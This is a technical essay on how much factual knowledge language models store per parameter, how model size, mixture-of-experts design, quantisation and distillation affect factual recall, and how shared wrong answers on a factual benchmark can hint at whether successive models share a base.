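A model can hold part of a fact. If training raises the probability it gives the right year from 1 in 500 to 1 in 10, it has stored about 5.6 of the 9 bits needed to identify the year, but it will still usually answer wrongly. A smaller successor could therefore keep more than half of its predecessor's information about a set of dates but lose most of the points on a test of them.

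### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity using short biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun. Specifying one of the 67,200 possible birth dates takes 16 bits, and specifying one of the 300 universities takes about 8. The biography also gave the city where the person worked, but this followed from the employer and so added no information. In total, a biography held 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

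In "Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3" (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models similar to GPT-2, with 1 million to 500 million parameters, on biographies of between 10,000 and 10 million people. They used the probability each model gave to the right details to calculate how many bits it had stored. The best models stored just over 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, and none exceeded 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

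The models could also use most of this knowledge. After training on questions and answers about half of the people, they could answer questions about the other half. Only models at the limit of their capacity did noticeably worse at this than at completing the original biographies.

The 2-bit figure depends heavily on the training conditions.

| Condition | Capacity for the useful facts |
|---|---|
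| Each fact appears 1,000 times | about 2 bits per parameter |
| Each fact appears 100 times | about 1 bit per parameter |
| 100 times, with seven-eighths of the text about other random people | up to 20 times lower than without the extra text |
| The same mixture, with a marker at the start of each useful passage | about 2 times lower than without the extra text |
| 1,000 times, with the trained weights then rounded to 8 bits each | about 2 bits per parameter |
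| 1,000 times, with the trained weights then rounded to 4 bits each | about 0.7 bits per parameter |

The 1,000 appearances were mostly different wordings of the same facts. Recall depends on varied wording as well as repetition. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes experiments in which models could answer questions about a fact only if they had seen it phrased in several ways during pretraining.

### Where the figure of 3.6 comes from

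In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues used random strings instead of facts. Each string had 64 tokens (the units of text a model reads) drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict one better than chance only by memorising it.

"How much do language models memorize?" reports training models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on increasingly large sets of strings. The amount each model memorised rose with the size of the set, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This is a lower bound on capacity, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the strings. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit weights raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

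*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with random labels, which found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The number of bits per parameter clearly depends on what the model has to store and how it is trained, so we can't use it to count the facts in a commercial model. But in all three studies, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If two models are trained the same way, the one with half the parameters should hold about half as much.

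### Why accuracy follows the logarithm of size

The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 got essentially none of IKP's fifth-tier questions right, although the few hundred facts in that tier would easily fit in a model of its size. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters can store about 220 million founding years, not counting the names that go with them. The model misses the fifth-tier facts because it has a huge amount of other material to learn, and training reinforces common facts far more often than rare ones.

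As facts get rarer, there are more of them. Suppose the facts in a training set fall into four bands.

| Band | Number of facts | Documents that state each fact |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 100,000 |
| B | 10 million | 10,000 |
| C | 100 million | 1,000 |
| D | 1 billion | 100 |

If models learn the most common facts first, a model with room for 1 million facts learns band A. A model needs room for 11 million to learn band B as well, and 111 million to add band C. On a test with 25 questions from each band, these three models score 25%, 50% and 75%. Each extra 25 points takes roughly ten times the capacity, so accuracy rises with the logarithm of size.

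Real models don't have such a sharp cut-off, but their recall of a fact similarly depends on both their size and how often the fact appears in their training data. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) combines both factors in a single formula for factual recall. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* estimated that the models of 2022 would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in their training data.

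The logarithmic relationship also depends on which questions the test includes. If the test in the example drew its questions at random from all 1.1 billion facts, about 90% would come from band D, and the three models would score about 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Accuracy would then rise in direct proportion to size. IKP has the same number of questions in each tier. The open models that define its tiers have about 0.5, 8, 32, 235 and 1,000 billion parameters, so each is several times larger than the one before. This design helps produce a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but it isn't the whole explanation, because SimpleQA scores for ten open models also fit such a line well.

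### Turning a score gap into a size ratio

Li fitted a line to 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

accuracy (%) = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Each tenfold increase in parameters therefore adds about 15.9 points. To find the size ratio that would produce a given gap, we can turn this around:

size ratio = 10^(gap / 15.9)

| Older → newer model | Drop (points) | Size ratio needed |
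|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 → GPT-4o | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku → Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 → V3.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → Sonnet 4 | 21.5 | 22 |

The true ratio for the two DeepSeek models is almost certainly 1.

The size estimate for any one model has a 90% range of about a factor of 3.2 in either direction, which corresponds to 8 points of accuracy. The Haiku gap is smaller than that, so the score is no real evidence that Anthropic made Haiku 4.5 about a third of the size of its predecessor, though it could easily have done so. Comparing two models involves two errors, and if they are independent, the range for the ratio is a factor of about 5.2, or 11 points. The range may be narrower for models from one developer, because their errors are probably similar.

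The Sonnet gap is well outside this range. Taken literally, it would mean that Anthropic replaced a model of about 1.1 trillion parameters with one of about 49 billion. But when both models use thinking mode, the gap is 4.2 points, which implies a parameter ratio of only 1.8. Turning on thinking doesn't change how many parameters a model has, so at least one of these ratios must be badly wrong.

A gap this large can also appear between models of the same size. Nex-N1, another company's modified version of DeepSeek V3.1, has the same 671 billion parameters but scored 38.4%, about 20 points lower. Size alone is therefore a poor explanation for the Sonnet drop without other evidence that Sonnet 4 is much smaller.

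The line is more accurate when one developer trains several sizes of model in much the same way. The next table compares its predicted gains with the actual ones.

| Smaller → larger model | Size ratio | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B → 27B | 2.3 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| gpt-oss 20B → 120B | 6.0 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | 8.9 | 15.1 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash → V4 Pro, without thinking | 5.6 | 11.9 | −14.7 |
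| DeepSeek V4 Flash → V4 Pro, with thinking | 5.6 | 11.9 | 4.3 |

These models helped to set the line, so the good matches are not a fully independent test, but they do suggest that a smaller model from the same training programme holds fewer facts by roughly the expected amount. DeepSeek is probably an exception because, with thinking turned off, V4 Pro abstained on about 64% of the fifth-tier questions and V4 Flash on only about 7%.

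### Why a cheaper model need not know less

Many recent models use a design called a mixture of experts. Some of their layers contain many blocks, called "experts", and a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. A model's total parameters include every expert, while its active parameters are those it uses for one token. The computation needed per token depends mostly on the number of active parameters, so a large model can still run with fairly little computation.

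Total parameter count matters more for recall than active parameter count. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's calibration, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy (an R² of 0.67), and active parameters explained 41%. Part of this difference may arise because active counts vary less than totals, which tends to lower R².

Controlled experiments give stronger evidence. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) trained models on phone books of different lengths and recorded the longest one for which each model could recall more than 90% of the requested numbers. Mixture-of-experts models matched ordinary "dense" models with the same total number of parameters, even when the router chose only 2 of 64 experts. A mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model with ten times as many.

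In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with biographies, a model with 32 experts per layer had a capacity only 1.3 times lower than that of a dense model with the same total number of parameters, even though it used just 8.8% of its parameters at a time. When each fact appeared 100 times in training instead of 1,000, its capacity was 1.5 times lower.

This is probably because a single question needs only a few of the model's facts. Different experts can hold different facts, and the router only has to send the question to the experts that hold the relevant ones.

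Alibaba's Qwen3 Next has 80 billion parameters, of which only about 3 billion are active. It scored 56.4% on IKP, close to the 57.0% of Llama 3 70B and far above the 31.8% of Llama 3.2 3B. A successor that is faster or cheaper than its predecessor may have fewer active parameters but just as many in total, so a lower price is weak evidence that it holds fewer facts.

### Recall at a fixed size has barely improved

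A small new model can often match a much larger old one at reasoning. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) argues that models' ability per parameter, or "capability density", rises steadily as data, algorithms and model designs improve. Li cites a doubling time of about 3.5 months. If the number of facts a model can hold per parameter rose in the same way, a much smaller successor could hold as many facts as its predecessor.

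To test this, Li estimated how accuracy changed with release date across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, controlling for size. If density doubled every 3.5 months, it would add about 1.3 points a month to accuracy at a fixed size. The actual gain on IKP was 0.13 points a month, which is not statistically different from zero.

The table compares this with the trends on four other benchmarks, using scores that developers had published.

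| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Gain at a fixed size (points a month) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science reasoning | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | harder academic questions | 0.82 |
| MMLU | academic questions | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 0.03 |

Models of a given size score about 24 points higher each year on GPQA Diamond but barely improve on SimpleQA, although the SimpleQA figure comes from only ten models. A developer could therefore replace a model with a smaller one that does better on reasoning tests but can't recall many of the rarer facts that the older model could.

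This doesn't refute the general density trend, which concerns broader abilities. It also doesn't rule out slow progress on facts. The upper end of Li's 95% range is 0.33 points a month, or about 4 points a year, roughly the gain from making a model almost twice as large. Newer models' greater caution could also hide some progress, because IKP gives no credit for abstentions. But the first version of the study penalised wrong answers and found no improvement either, so caution probably isn't hiding a large gain.

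### Models of the same size can know different things

A model's capacity limits how many facts it can store, but it may store far fewer. It also needs parameters for grammar, reasoning and following instructions, and nobody has measured how much of a commercial model's capacity holds facts.

A smaller model can't memorise everything in its training text. Morris and colleagues point out that one model with 8 billion parameters was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly 1/2,000 of that amount. Text is repetitive and compresses well, so the real gap is smaller, but the model still can't store most of the detail. In their experiments on real text, models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, then shifted towards learning patterns that many passages share.

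The number of facts a model can hold depends on its training data. In the biography experiments, adding a large amount of unrelated text reduced the capacity for useful facts by a factor of up to 20, even though each useful fact still appeared 100 times. When each useful fact appeared 1,000 times alongside the unrelated text, capacity was only 1.3 times lower than with 100 appearances and no added text. Added text that repeated the same few facts caused no loss. A successor trained on a different mix of data could therefore know fewer obscure facts than a predecessor of the same size.

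Recall also depends on the kind of fact. Li found that models knew the founding years of journals about 20 percentage points more often than the journals' prominence would predict, and those of towns and other places 31 points less often than predicted. Bibliographies are full of journal names and dates, while a town's founding year may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia page. If a developer removed many bibliographies from the training data, the next model might lose journal dates and little else. A smaller model would be more likely to lose rare facts of every kind.

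A smaller successor can recall more facts than its predecessor. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, less than half as many as DeepSeek V3, but it scored 74.8% on IKP, compared with 68.8% for V3. The higher score doesn't seem to come from extra guessing, since both models gave almost the same share of wrong answers in the fifth tier (15% and 16%). DeepSeek may have used better data or repeated rare facts more often. On average, newer models don't recall more facts for their size, but V4 Flash does, so a confirmed reduction in size doesn't prove that a successor lost facts.

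A newer model with as many parameters as its predecessor may still hold fewer facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the weights of trained models from 16 bits to 4, the models' capacity for facts fell by more than half. Companies use this kind of compression to make models cheaper to run, and they don't always disclose it. The loss may be smaller in a model that isn't already storing as many facts as it can, or in one that its developer trained with the rounding in mind. For open models, the loss is easy to check by running the same questions on the original and compressed weights.

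## What distillation passes on to a smaller model

A smaller successor may score lower because it can store fewer facts. Training it by distillation, with a larger model as the teacher, could have made the drop larger or smaller. Experiments so far suggest that distillation changes a model's recall only slightly but can make the model much more likely to guess.

### Three ways to learn from a teacher

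In the simplest form, often called hard distillation, the teacher generates answers to a set of prompts and the student is trained to predict that text. A developer needs only the teacher's answers, so this works even through a commercial API. The student is trained only on the facts in those answers. If a million answers state five facts each, that is at most 5 million facts, many of them seen only once. If no prompt concerns towns in Maine, the training text won't include the year Eliot, Maine, was founded, even if the teacher can state it correctly.

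In soft distillation, the student reads ordinary text and learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. The usual measure of the mismatch is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ T(v) × log( T(v) / S(v) )

T(v) is the probability that the teacher gives to token v, and S(v) is the student's. For each token, the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two and weights it by the teacher's probability. The sum is zero when the models agree exactly, and large when the student gives little probability to a token that the teacher favours. Developers often combine this with ordinary training on the text:

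loss = (1 − α) × text loss + α × KL

α sets how much the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, from not at all at α = 0 to entirely at α = 1. The student is trained on text containing every fact, but as α rises, how well it learns a fact depends more on whether the teacher gave the right word a high probability.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher scores them. Developers usually use reverse KL, which swaps S and T in the formula, so each token is weighted by the probability the student gives it. If the student gives almost no probability to 1810, Eliot's founding year, reverse KL mainly pushes it away from the wrong years it favours and only weakly towards 1810.

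The student's feedback also depends on how the teacher scores the attempt. If the teacher supplies its probabilities for every token, they include one for the right year. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the teacher scores only the words the student wrote, its probabilities for all other words are lost. A student that wrote "1790" then learns that this was a poor answer, but not that 1810 was the right one. In both versions, the student gets no feedback on subjects it never writes about.

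### Separating the teacher's effect from the effect of size

To find out what the teacher contributed, we need a control: a model of the student's size, trained on the same data without a teacher. The change between generations then splits into two parts:

student − predecessor = (control − predecessor) + (student − control)

Suppose a predecessor scores 60% and its distilled successor 52%. If the control scores 50%, the smaller model would have lost 10 points without a teacher, and distillation recovered 2 of them. If the control scores 54%, the smaller model would have lost only 6 points, and distillation cost another 2. The drop is 8 points in both cases, so we can't tell them apart without the control. (The first part also includes any change in training data since the predecessor.)

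A company can also replace an old model with a small one that learned from its newest large model rather than from the old one. No facts then had to pass from the old model to the small one, so "transfer loss" is the wrong description of the gap between their factual recall scores.

### Memorised passages

In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) made the equal-size comparison using Pythia, a family of open models. They fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion parameters on a million short passages from the web. They then trained two models with 1.4 billion parameters on the same passages, a student that learned to match the teacher's probabilities and a control that learned from the text alone. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, when given the first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly.

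The teacher memorised 0.33% of the passages, the control 0.17% and the student 0.07%. The student memorised only 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the control had not.

The comparison includes only passages that a model of the student's size failed to memorise without a teacher. The apparent 99% loss in transfer therefore shows that having a teacher did almost nothing to make up for the student's smaller size. It doesn't show that distillation lost the other 1,937 passages.

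A different count shows the cost of distillation. The teacher and the control both memorised another 1,372 passages, of which the student memorised 676. Size can't explain why it missed the other 696, because the control was equally small. (These counts combine three training runs of each small model.)

Borkar and colleagues attribute this loss to the training objective. Ordinary training pushes a model to give the exact next word a high probability, even in a passage that is hard for it to predict. The control gave high probability to the exact words of the 696 passages, while the student spread its probability over many words. The student was slightly better than the control at predicting text it had not seen, so it had not simply learned less from the passages.

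The researchers also tested hard distillation by having the teacher continue each passage from its first 50 tokens. The student trained on these continuations memorised the same share of passages overall, 0.07%, but inherited 50 of the 1,955 (still under 3%) instead of 18. Training on the teacher's text may pass on slightly more of its rare material, perhaps because the student has to learn the exact words.

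Distilled students also memorised less than their controls in the OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. These results are weak evidence about scores on a factual test, because reproducing 50 tokens exactly is much harder than giving a founding year, and the collection contained no duplicate passages, whereas most facts appear in several wordings.

### Recall with and without a teacher

He, Yen and colleagues (2026) measured recall directly in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*. They trained students with 1 billion parameters at two stages, pretraining and mid-training. Mid-training comes between pretraining and post-training and uses a smaller, carefully chosen body of text. In the pretraining experiment, the students started from random weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. In the mid-training experiment, they started from a model already trained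 on 4 trillion tokens and trained on another 60 billion. Both experiments used the same mixture of data and included controls trained without a teacher.

In pretraining, a moderate amount of forward-KL distillation improved both reasoning and recall. In mid-training, distillation improved reasoning, but every setting scored below the control on recall. The table shows mid-training results with forward KL and α = 0.5, for teachers with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Average recall is the mean score on the factual question sets TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, calculated from the published results.

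| Test | No teacher | 7B teacher | 13B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 56.7% | 53.9% | 54.2% |
| Natural Questions | 25.5% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| SimpleQA | 8.7% | 8.4% | 8.1% |
| Average recall | 30.3% | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 40.4% | 57.8% | 52.7% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice academic questions) | 43.6% | 49.5% | 47.5% |
| Average recall after post-training | 27.5% | 27.4% | 28.4% |

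The distilled students scored about 1.3 points lower on recall than the control, and the drop was no smaller with the larger teacher. The gap disappeared after all the models went through the same post-training, which didn't involve a teacher, partly because the control lost more recall during that stage than the students did.

Halving a model's size lowers its IKP score by about 4.8 points on Li's calibration line. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the student's size usually matters more than whether it had a teacher. The experiments used small students, and a commercial developer might distil for much longer or at several stages.

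The students with a teacher scored 4 to 6 points higher on MMLU's multiple-choice questions about academic subjects but recalled slightly fewer facts in open-ended tests. A distilled model could therefore look more knowledgeable than its predecessor on a popular benchmark like MMLU and still do worse on IKP or SimpleQA.

Scores from finished models also suggest that distillation has little effect on recall. He and colleagues cite Google's Gemma family as an example of a developer using distillation in its main training process. In Li's results, the four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters score 0.5 to 3.8 points below the calibration line's predictions for their sizes. This isn't a controlled comparison, because these models were used to fit the line and other models on it may also have been distilled. But if distillation destroyed a large share of a model's facts, we would expect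 a bigger shortfall.

### Why reasoning passes on more easily than rare facts

When a student model is trained on a thousand worked solutions, the same few steps can recur hundreds of times, but the model has to learn each rare fact separately.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) compares training a small model on reasoning written by other models with training it on questions and final answers alone. An untuned Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters solved 0.8% of GSM8K problems. Training on questions and final answers raised this to 3.4%, while training on reasoning written by GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview raised it to 52–55%. Part of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format, since the untuned model got almost nothing right. On MATH, a harder benchmark, the reasoning added at most 5 points over questions and answers alone.

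Soft distillation has another bias towards reasoning. A study by He and colleagues found that teachers were more confident about the next token in mathematics and instruction-following data than in ordinary web text, and that their confident predictions were also more often right.

The facts a student has yet to learn tend to be those its teacher is least sure about. He et al. sorted factual questions into five equal groups by how uncertain the teacher was at the start of the answer. By the end of pretraining, a model trained without a teacher had learned 67% of the facts in the most certain group and only 5% of those in the least certain. So when distillation starts in mid-training, the student has already learned most of the facts the teacher is confident about.

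The teacher's uncertainty about the right word weakens the student's learning by an amount we can calculate. Suppose the student gives the right word a probability s and the teacher gives it t. Ordinary training raises the student's score for that word in proportion to 1 − s. Forward KL, without extra smoothing of the probabilities, raises it in proportion to t − s. The table shows the forward KL increase as a share of the ordinary training increase, assuming s is 1%.

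| Teacher's probability for the right word | Half text, half teacher (α = 0.5) | Teacher only (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 75% | 49% |
| 5% | 52% | 4% |

He and colleagues measured this at α = 0.5 and found that the push for the least certain facts was about half its normal strength, as the calculation predicts. A student can therefore train on text that contains a rare fact and learn the fact only weakly, because the teacher's probabilities pull the student towards other answers.

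Their remedy, Switch Distillation, uses the teacher only for the 20% of tokens where it is most confident and trains on the text for the rest. With the 7B teacher, it raised GSM8K to 69.7% after mid-training and kept average recall at 29.3%. After post-training, average recall was 28.2%, slightly above the control's 27.5%. Developers can therefore avoid most of this loss, so outsiders can't assume every distilled model has it.

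### How a student can learn to invent answers

Suppose a teacher model can correctly give the founding years of a thousand small towns, and a student model is trained on its confident answers. Each town's founding year appears in only one example, but all thousand examples state a year confidently. The student therefore gets far more training in naming a year than in recalling the right one. When asked about a town whose founding year it hasn't learned, it may guess a plausible one.

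This is the same problem that Becker and colleagues tried to remove from fine-tuning data, and distillation can make it worse because the teacher knows much more than the student. Teaching the student to copy the teacher's "I don't know" doesn't fully solve it, because the student also needs to decline many questions that the teacher can answer.

A distilled model in Li's results shows what this might look like. DeepSeek trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on text written by R1, DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model. The table gives the overall IKP score and the fifth-tier breakdown, with abstentions calculated as the remainder.

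| Model | Overall | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (starting model) | 56.8% | 30% | 9% | 61% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B (student) | 57.2% | 36% | 36% | 28% |
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 70.3% | 68% | 15% | 17% |

The student's overall score is almost the same as that of Llama, the model it started from, and 13 points below that of R1, its teacher. Its attempt rate is much closer to R1's. On the fifth-tier questions, the student's attempt rate was about 33 percentage points higher than Llama's, and most of the additional answers were wrong. R1's 83% attempt rate on these questions is reasonable because it can answer most of them correctly, but the student can't.

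The student reasoned before answering and Llama did not, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that training in step-by-step reasoning can itself reduce abstention. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the change came from copying R1 in particular.

Soft distillation might lead a student to invent fewer facts, because the teacher's probabilities include its uncertainty as well as its top answer. But the teacher may assign high probability to a fact that the student can't store. Zhan and colleagues note that forward KL pushes a small student to cover everything the teacher rates as likely, which can leave it giving probability to invalid answers. For instance, a student that can't distinguish four similar towns may spread its probability over all four founding years and then state one of them.

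On-policy distillation corrects a student's mistakes only if the teacher scores them lower than correct answers. Zhan and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from small Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 students and compared the scores that larger teachers gave the right and wrong ones. On SuperGPQA, a set of specialist academic questions, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen teacher scored the wrong answer higher on 66% of questions. For the Gemma teachers, the figure was about 38%. The scores cover whole responses, so length or style may account for some of these results, but a student can still get a better score for a wrong answer than for a right one.

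### GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini

Li gives one example of knowledge loss in a smaller successor. GPT-4o mini scored 55.4% on IKP, compared with 62.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The responses look more like lost knowledge than greater caution. The table shows the five harder tiers, with the older model's figure first. The abstention figures are approximate and were calculated as the remainder.

| Tier | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
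|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% → 89% | 5% → 10% | 1% → 1% |
| 4 | 75% → 65% | 21% → 32% | 4% → 3% |
| 5 | 48% → 25% | 25% → 48% | 27% → 27% |
| 6 | 13% → 7% | 64% → 71% | 23% → 22% |
| 7 | 8% → 5% | 53% → 60% | 39% → 35% |

Abstentions barely changed in any tier, and wrong answers replaced correct ones, so greater caution can't explain the drop. GPT-4o mini either lacked the facts or couldn't retrieve them.

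The reason for the 6.8-point gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini is much harder to establish. Taken at face value, the gap implies that GPT-3.5 Turbo had about 2.7 times as many parameters, but the 90% range for comparing two models runs from about 0.5 to 14 times. The scores alone therefore don't establish that GPT-4o mini is the smaller model.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), describes the model as the company's "most cost-efficient small model" and more than 60% cheaper than GPT-3.5 Turbo. It gives no parameter count, and "small" could mean small by 2024 standards rather than smaller than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The lower price is also weak evidence of a smaller model, since it could reflect cheaper hardware or a smaller profit margin. *OpenAI Launches Slimmer, Cheaper GPT-4o Mini* (Waters, 2024) describes the model as a "slimmed down" GPT-4o that replaces GPT-3.5, but this is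 a journalist's description and not a statement about how OpenAI trained it.

OpenAI has not published either model's size or said whether it distilled GPT-4o mini. If it did, the teacher was probably GPT-4o or another newer model, because OpenAI would have had little reason to copy the weaker model it was about to replace. GPT-4o mini may have failed to learn the missing facts because it was smaller, its training data differed, or its teacher gave weak supervision on rare facts. Only OpenAI could tell these explanations apart, by training a model of the same size without a teacher.

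The same uncertainty applies to Li's suggestion that "a different distillation approach" made GPT-5.4 nano score lower than GPT-5 nano on the third tier (59% against 75%), because the scores don't show how OpenAI trained either model.

Shared wrong answers are one sign of distillation that outsiders can look for, and Li used them to judge whether models were related. Li found that on questions both models got wrong, Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 gave the same wrong answer as each of several other companies' models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, 36–50% of the time. Li takes this as a sign that Baidu trained it heavily on other models' text.

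Anyone could run the same comparison between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o using the released responses. The sample would be small, because GPT-4o gave only about 30 wrong answers in the fifth and sixth tiers combined. High overlap would suggest that the models share a teacher, training data or weights. It wouldn't show how many facts GPT-4o mini would have known without a teacher.

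## Ruling out retraining, reasoning mode and forgetting

A newer model can score lower than its predecessor even if it has as many parameters and abstains no more often. Its developer may have retrained it on different data, later training may have weakened its recall of facts it had learned, or the evaluator may have run the two models in different reasoning modes. Outsiders can look for signs of each, but the signs of retraining are weaker than they first appear.

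### The GPT-5 line

GPT-5 scored 75.8% on IKP. The next four updates, GPT-5.1 to 5.4, scored 68.7%, 68.0%, 72.2% and 72.3%. GPT-5.5 then scored well above all of them. The table averages Li's results over the three hardest tiers, with abstentions as the remainder. Some rows add up to 101 because of rounding.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 21% | 32% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 11% | 55% |
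| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 18% | 52% |
| GPT-5.3 | 39% | 27% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 36% | 25% |

GPT-5.1 looks like a more cautious GPT-5. It abstained far more often, and its wrong answers fell by almost half while its correct ones fell by just over a quarter. If only the threshold for answering changed, about 59% of the dropped answers would have been right, which corresponds to a strict but believable penalty of at least 1.4 points per wrong answer.

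GPT-5.4, however, got fewer questions right than GPT-5 even though it abstained less, so greater caution can't explain the drop. Its wrong answers rose from 21% to 36%. The four updates probably don't share one explanation, even though their overall scores are similar.

### The test of shared wrong answers

OpenAI may have built the later models on new base models. Li checked for this by comparing the models' wrong answers, the same method that linked Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.1. It relies on models with the same weights repeating each other's mistakes.

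The test uses the 400 questions in the fifth and sixth tiers. It keeps only those that both models answered wrongly, leaving out abstentions, and calculates the share on which they gave the same wrong answer. Li calls this share "hallucination similarity" and interprets it as follows:

- At 0.30 or above, the models probably share the same base, provided that they also get many of the same questions right.
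- Between 0.10 and 0.30, they are probably related through further training or distillation.
- Below 0.10, with at least ten shared errors, they look like separately trained models. Pairs from different companies have a median of zero.

GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which Li takes to be the same base model run in different ways, gave the same wrong answer on 23 of 41 questions, a score of 0.56. Scores between successive updates were far lower. The last two columns of the next table give the chance, calculated from Li's counts, of seeing so few matches if the true rate were 30% or 10%.

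| Step | Same wrong answer | Score | Chance if the true rate is 30% | Chance if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 → 5.1 | 0 of 22 | 0.00 | 0.04% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 → 5.2 | 1 of 11 | 0.09 | 11% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 → 5.3 | 0 of 23 | 0.00 | 0.03% | 9% |
| GPT-5.3 → 5.4 | 4 of 48 | 0.08 | 0.03% | 47% |

All four scores are below 0.10, so Li puts every step in the "retrained" group. For three steps, the counts make it very unlikely that the models match as often as lightly modified copies do. But the samples are too small to rule out a looser relationship for any of the four. A second match between GPT-5.1 and 5.2 would have moved that pair into the "related" group. Li also notes that the test can't distinguish a model trained from scratch from one with a heavily modified base.

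Low scores are a bigger problem because related models can also get them. When Li tried the test on pairs publicly known to be related, three of the four pairs with at least ten shared errors scored below 0.10. NVIDIA made Nemotron 70B by training Llama 3.1 70B further, yet the two models gave the same wrong answer on only 1 of 12 questions. Li attributes this to heavy post-training, which can change a model's wrong answers while leaving most of its facts in place. A low score is therefore weak evidence that two models are unrelated, though a high score is fairly good evidence that they are related.

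The overlap in correct answers showed that Nemotron was derived from Llama. Of the questions that Nemotron or Llama answered correctly, 81% were answered correctly by both. The figure for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 is 66%, not far above the 56% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which come from different companies. This is weak evidence for retraining, because GPT-5.1 declines to answer more often than GPT-5, which would lower the overlap even if they shared a base.

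High scores can also be misleading. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 gave the same wrong answer on 8 of 21 questions, a score of 0.38. Li compared about 14,000 pairs of models from different companies, so a few high scores should occur by chance. Companies may also train on some of the same text.

The test works worst on cautious models because they give few wrong answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4 were both wrong on only four questions, so the test can't help explain the largest drop on IKP. Running both models with a forced-guess prompt should produce many more errors to compare.

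*The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) describes a stronger test by Kuditipudi, Huang, Zhu and others. It checks whether the probabilities one model gives to training examples correlate with the order in which another model was trained on them. A correlation suggests that the first model derives from the second, and the test still works after fine-tuning. But it requires at least part of the training order, which closed labs don't publish.

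### Other signs of a new base or new data

A later knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends, shows that a developer added new text. Willison's *GPT-5.2* (2025) lists a cutoff of 30 September 2024 for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and 31 August 2025 for GPT-5.2. OpenAI must therefore have trained GPT-5.2 on newer data, either from scratch or by continuing from an older model. GPT-5.1 has the same cutoff as GPT-5, so it could well be GPT-5 with different post-training, whatever its score on the shared-error test.

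Researcher Aaron Scher found that accuracy on a separate set of obscure factual questions halved between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, a much larger drop than Li found. A commenter suggested that GPT-5.2 was declining to answer more questions to avoid errors. Scher replied with a plot of how often each model guessed, and argued that the rate had changed far too little to explain the drop.

IKP supports Scher on this point. In the fifth tier, GPT-5.2 abstained slightly less than GPT-5.1 (27% against 30%), and its wrong answers rose from 4% to 13%. But its correct answers fell only from 66% to 60%, far less than a halving. The most likely reason for the difference is that the two tests cover different subjects. A halving on one narrow set of questions could mean that OpenAI's new data covered that subject less well, so it's poor evidence of how much the model lost overall.

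Comparing the models question by question can reveal this kind of change. Suppose a successor gives 130 fewer correct answers than its predecessor. It might have lost 140 and gained 10, or lost 300 and gained 170. We would expect the first result from a more cautious version of the same model. The second suggests that the two models learned different facts, especially if the gains and losses fall in different subjects. Running the predecessor a second time shows how many of these changes are noise.

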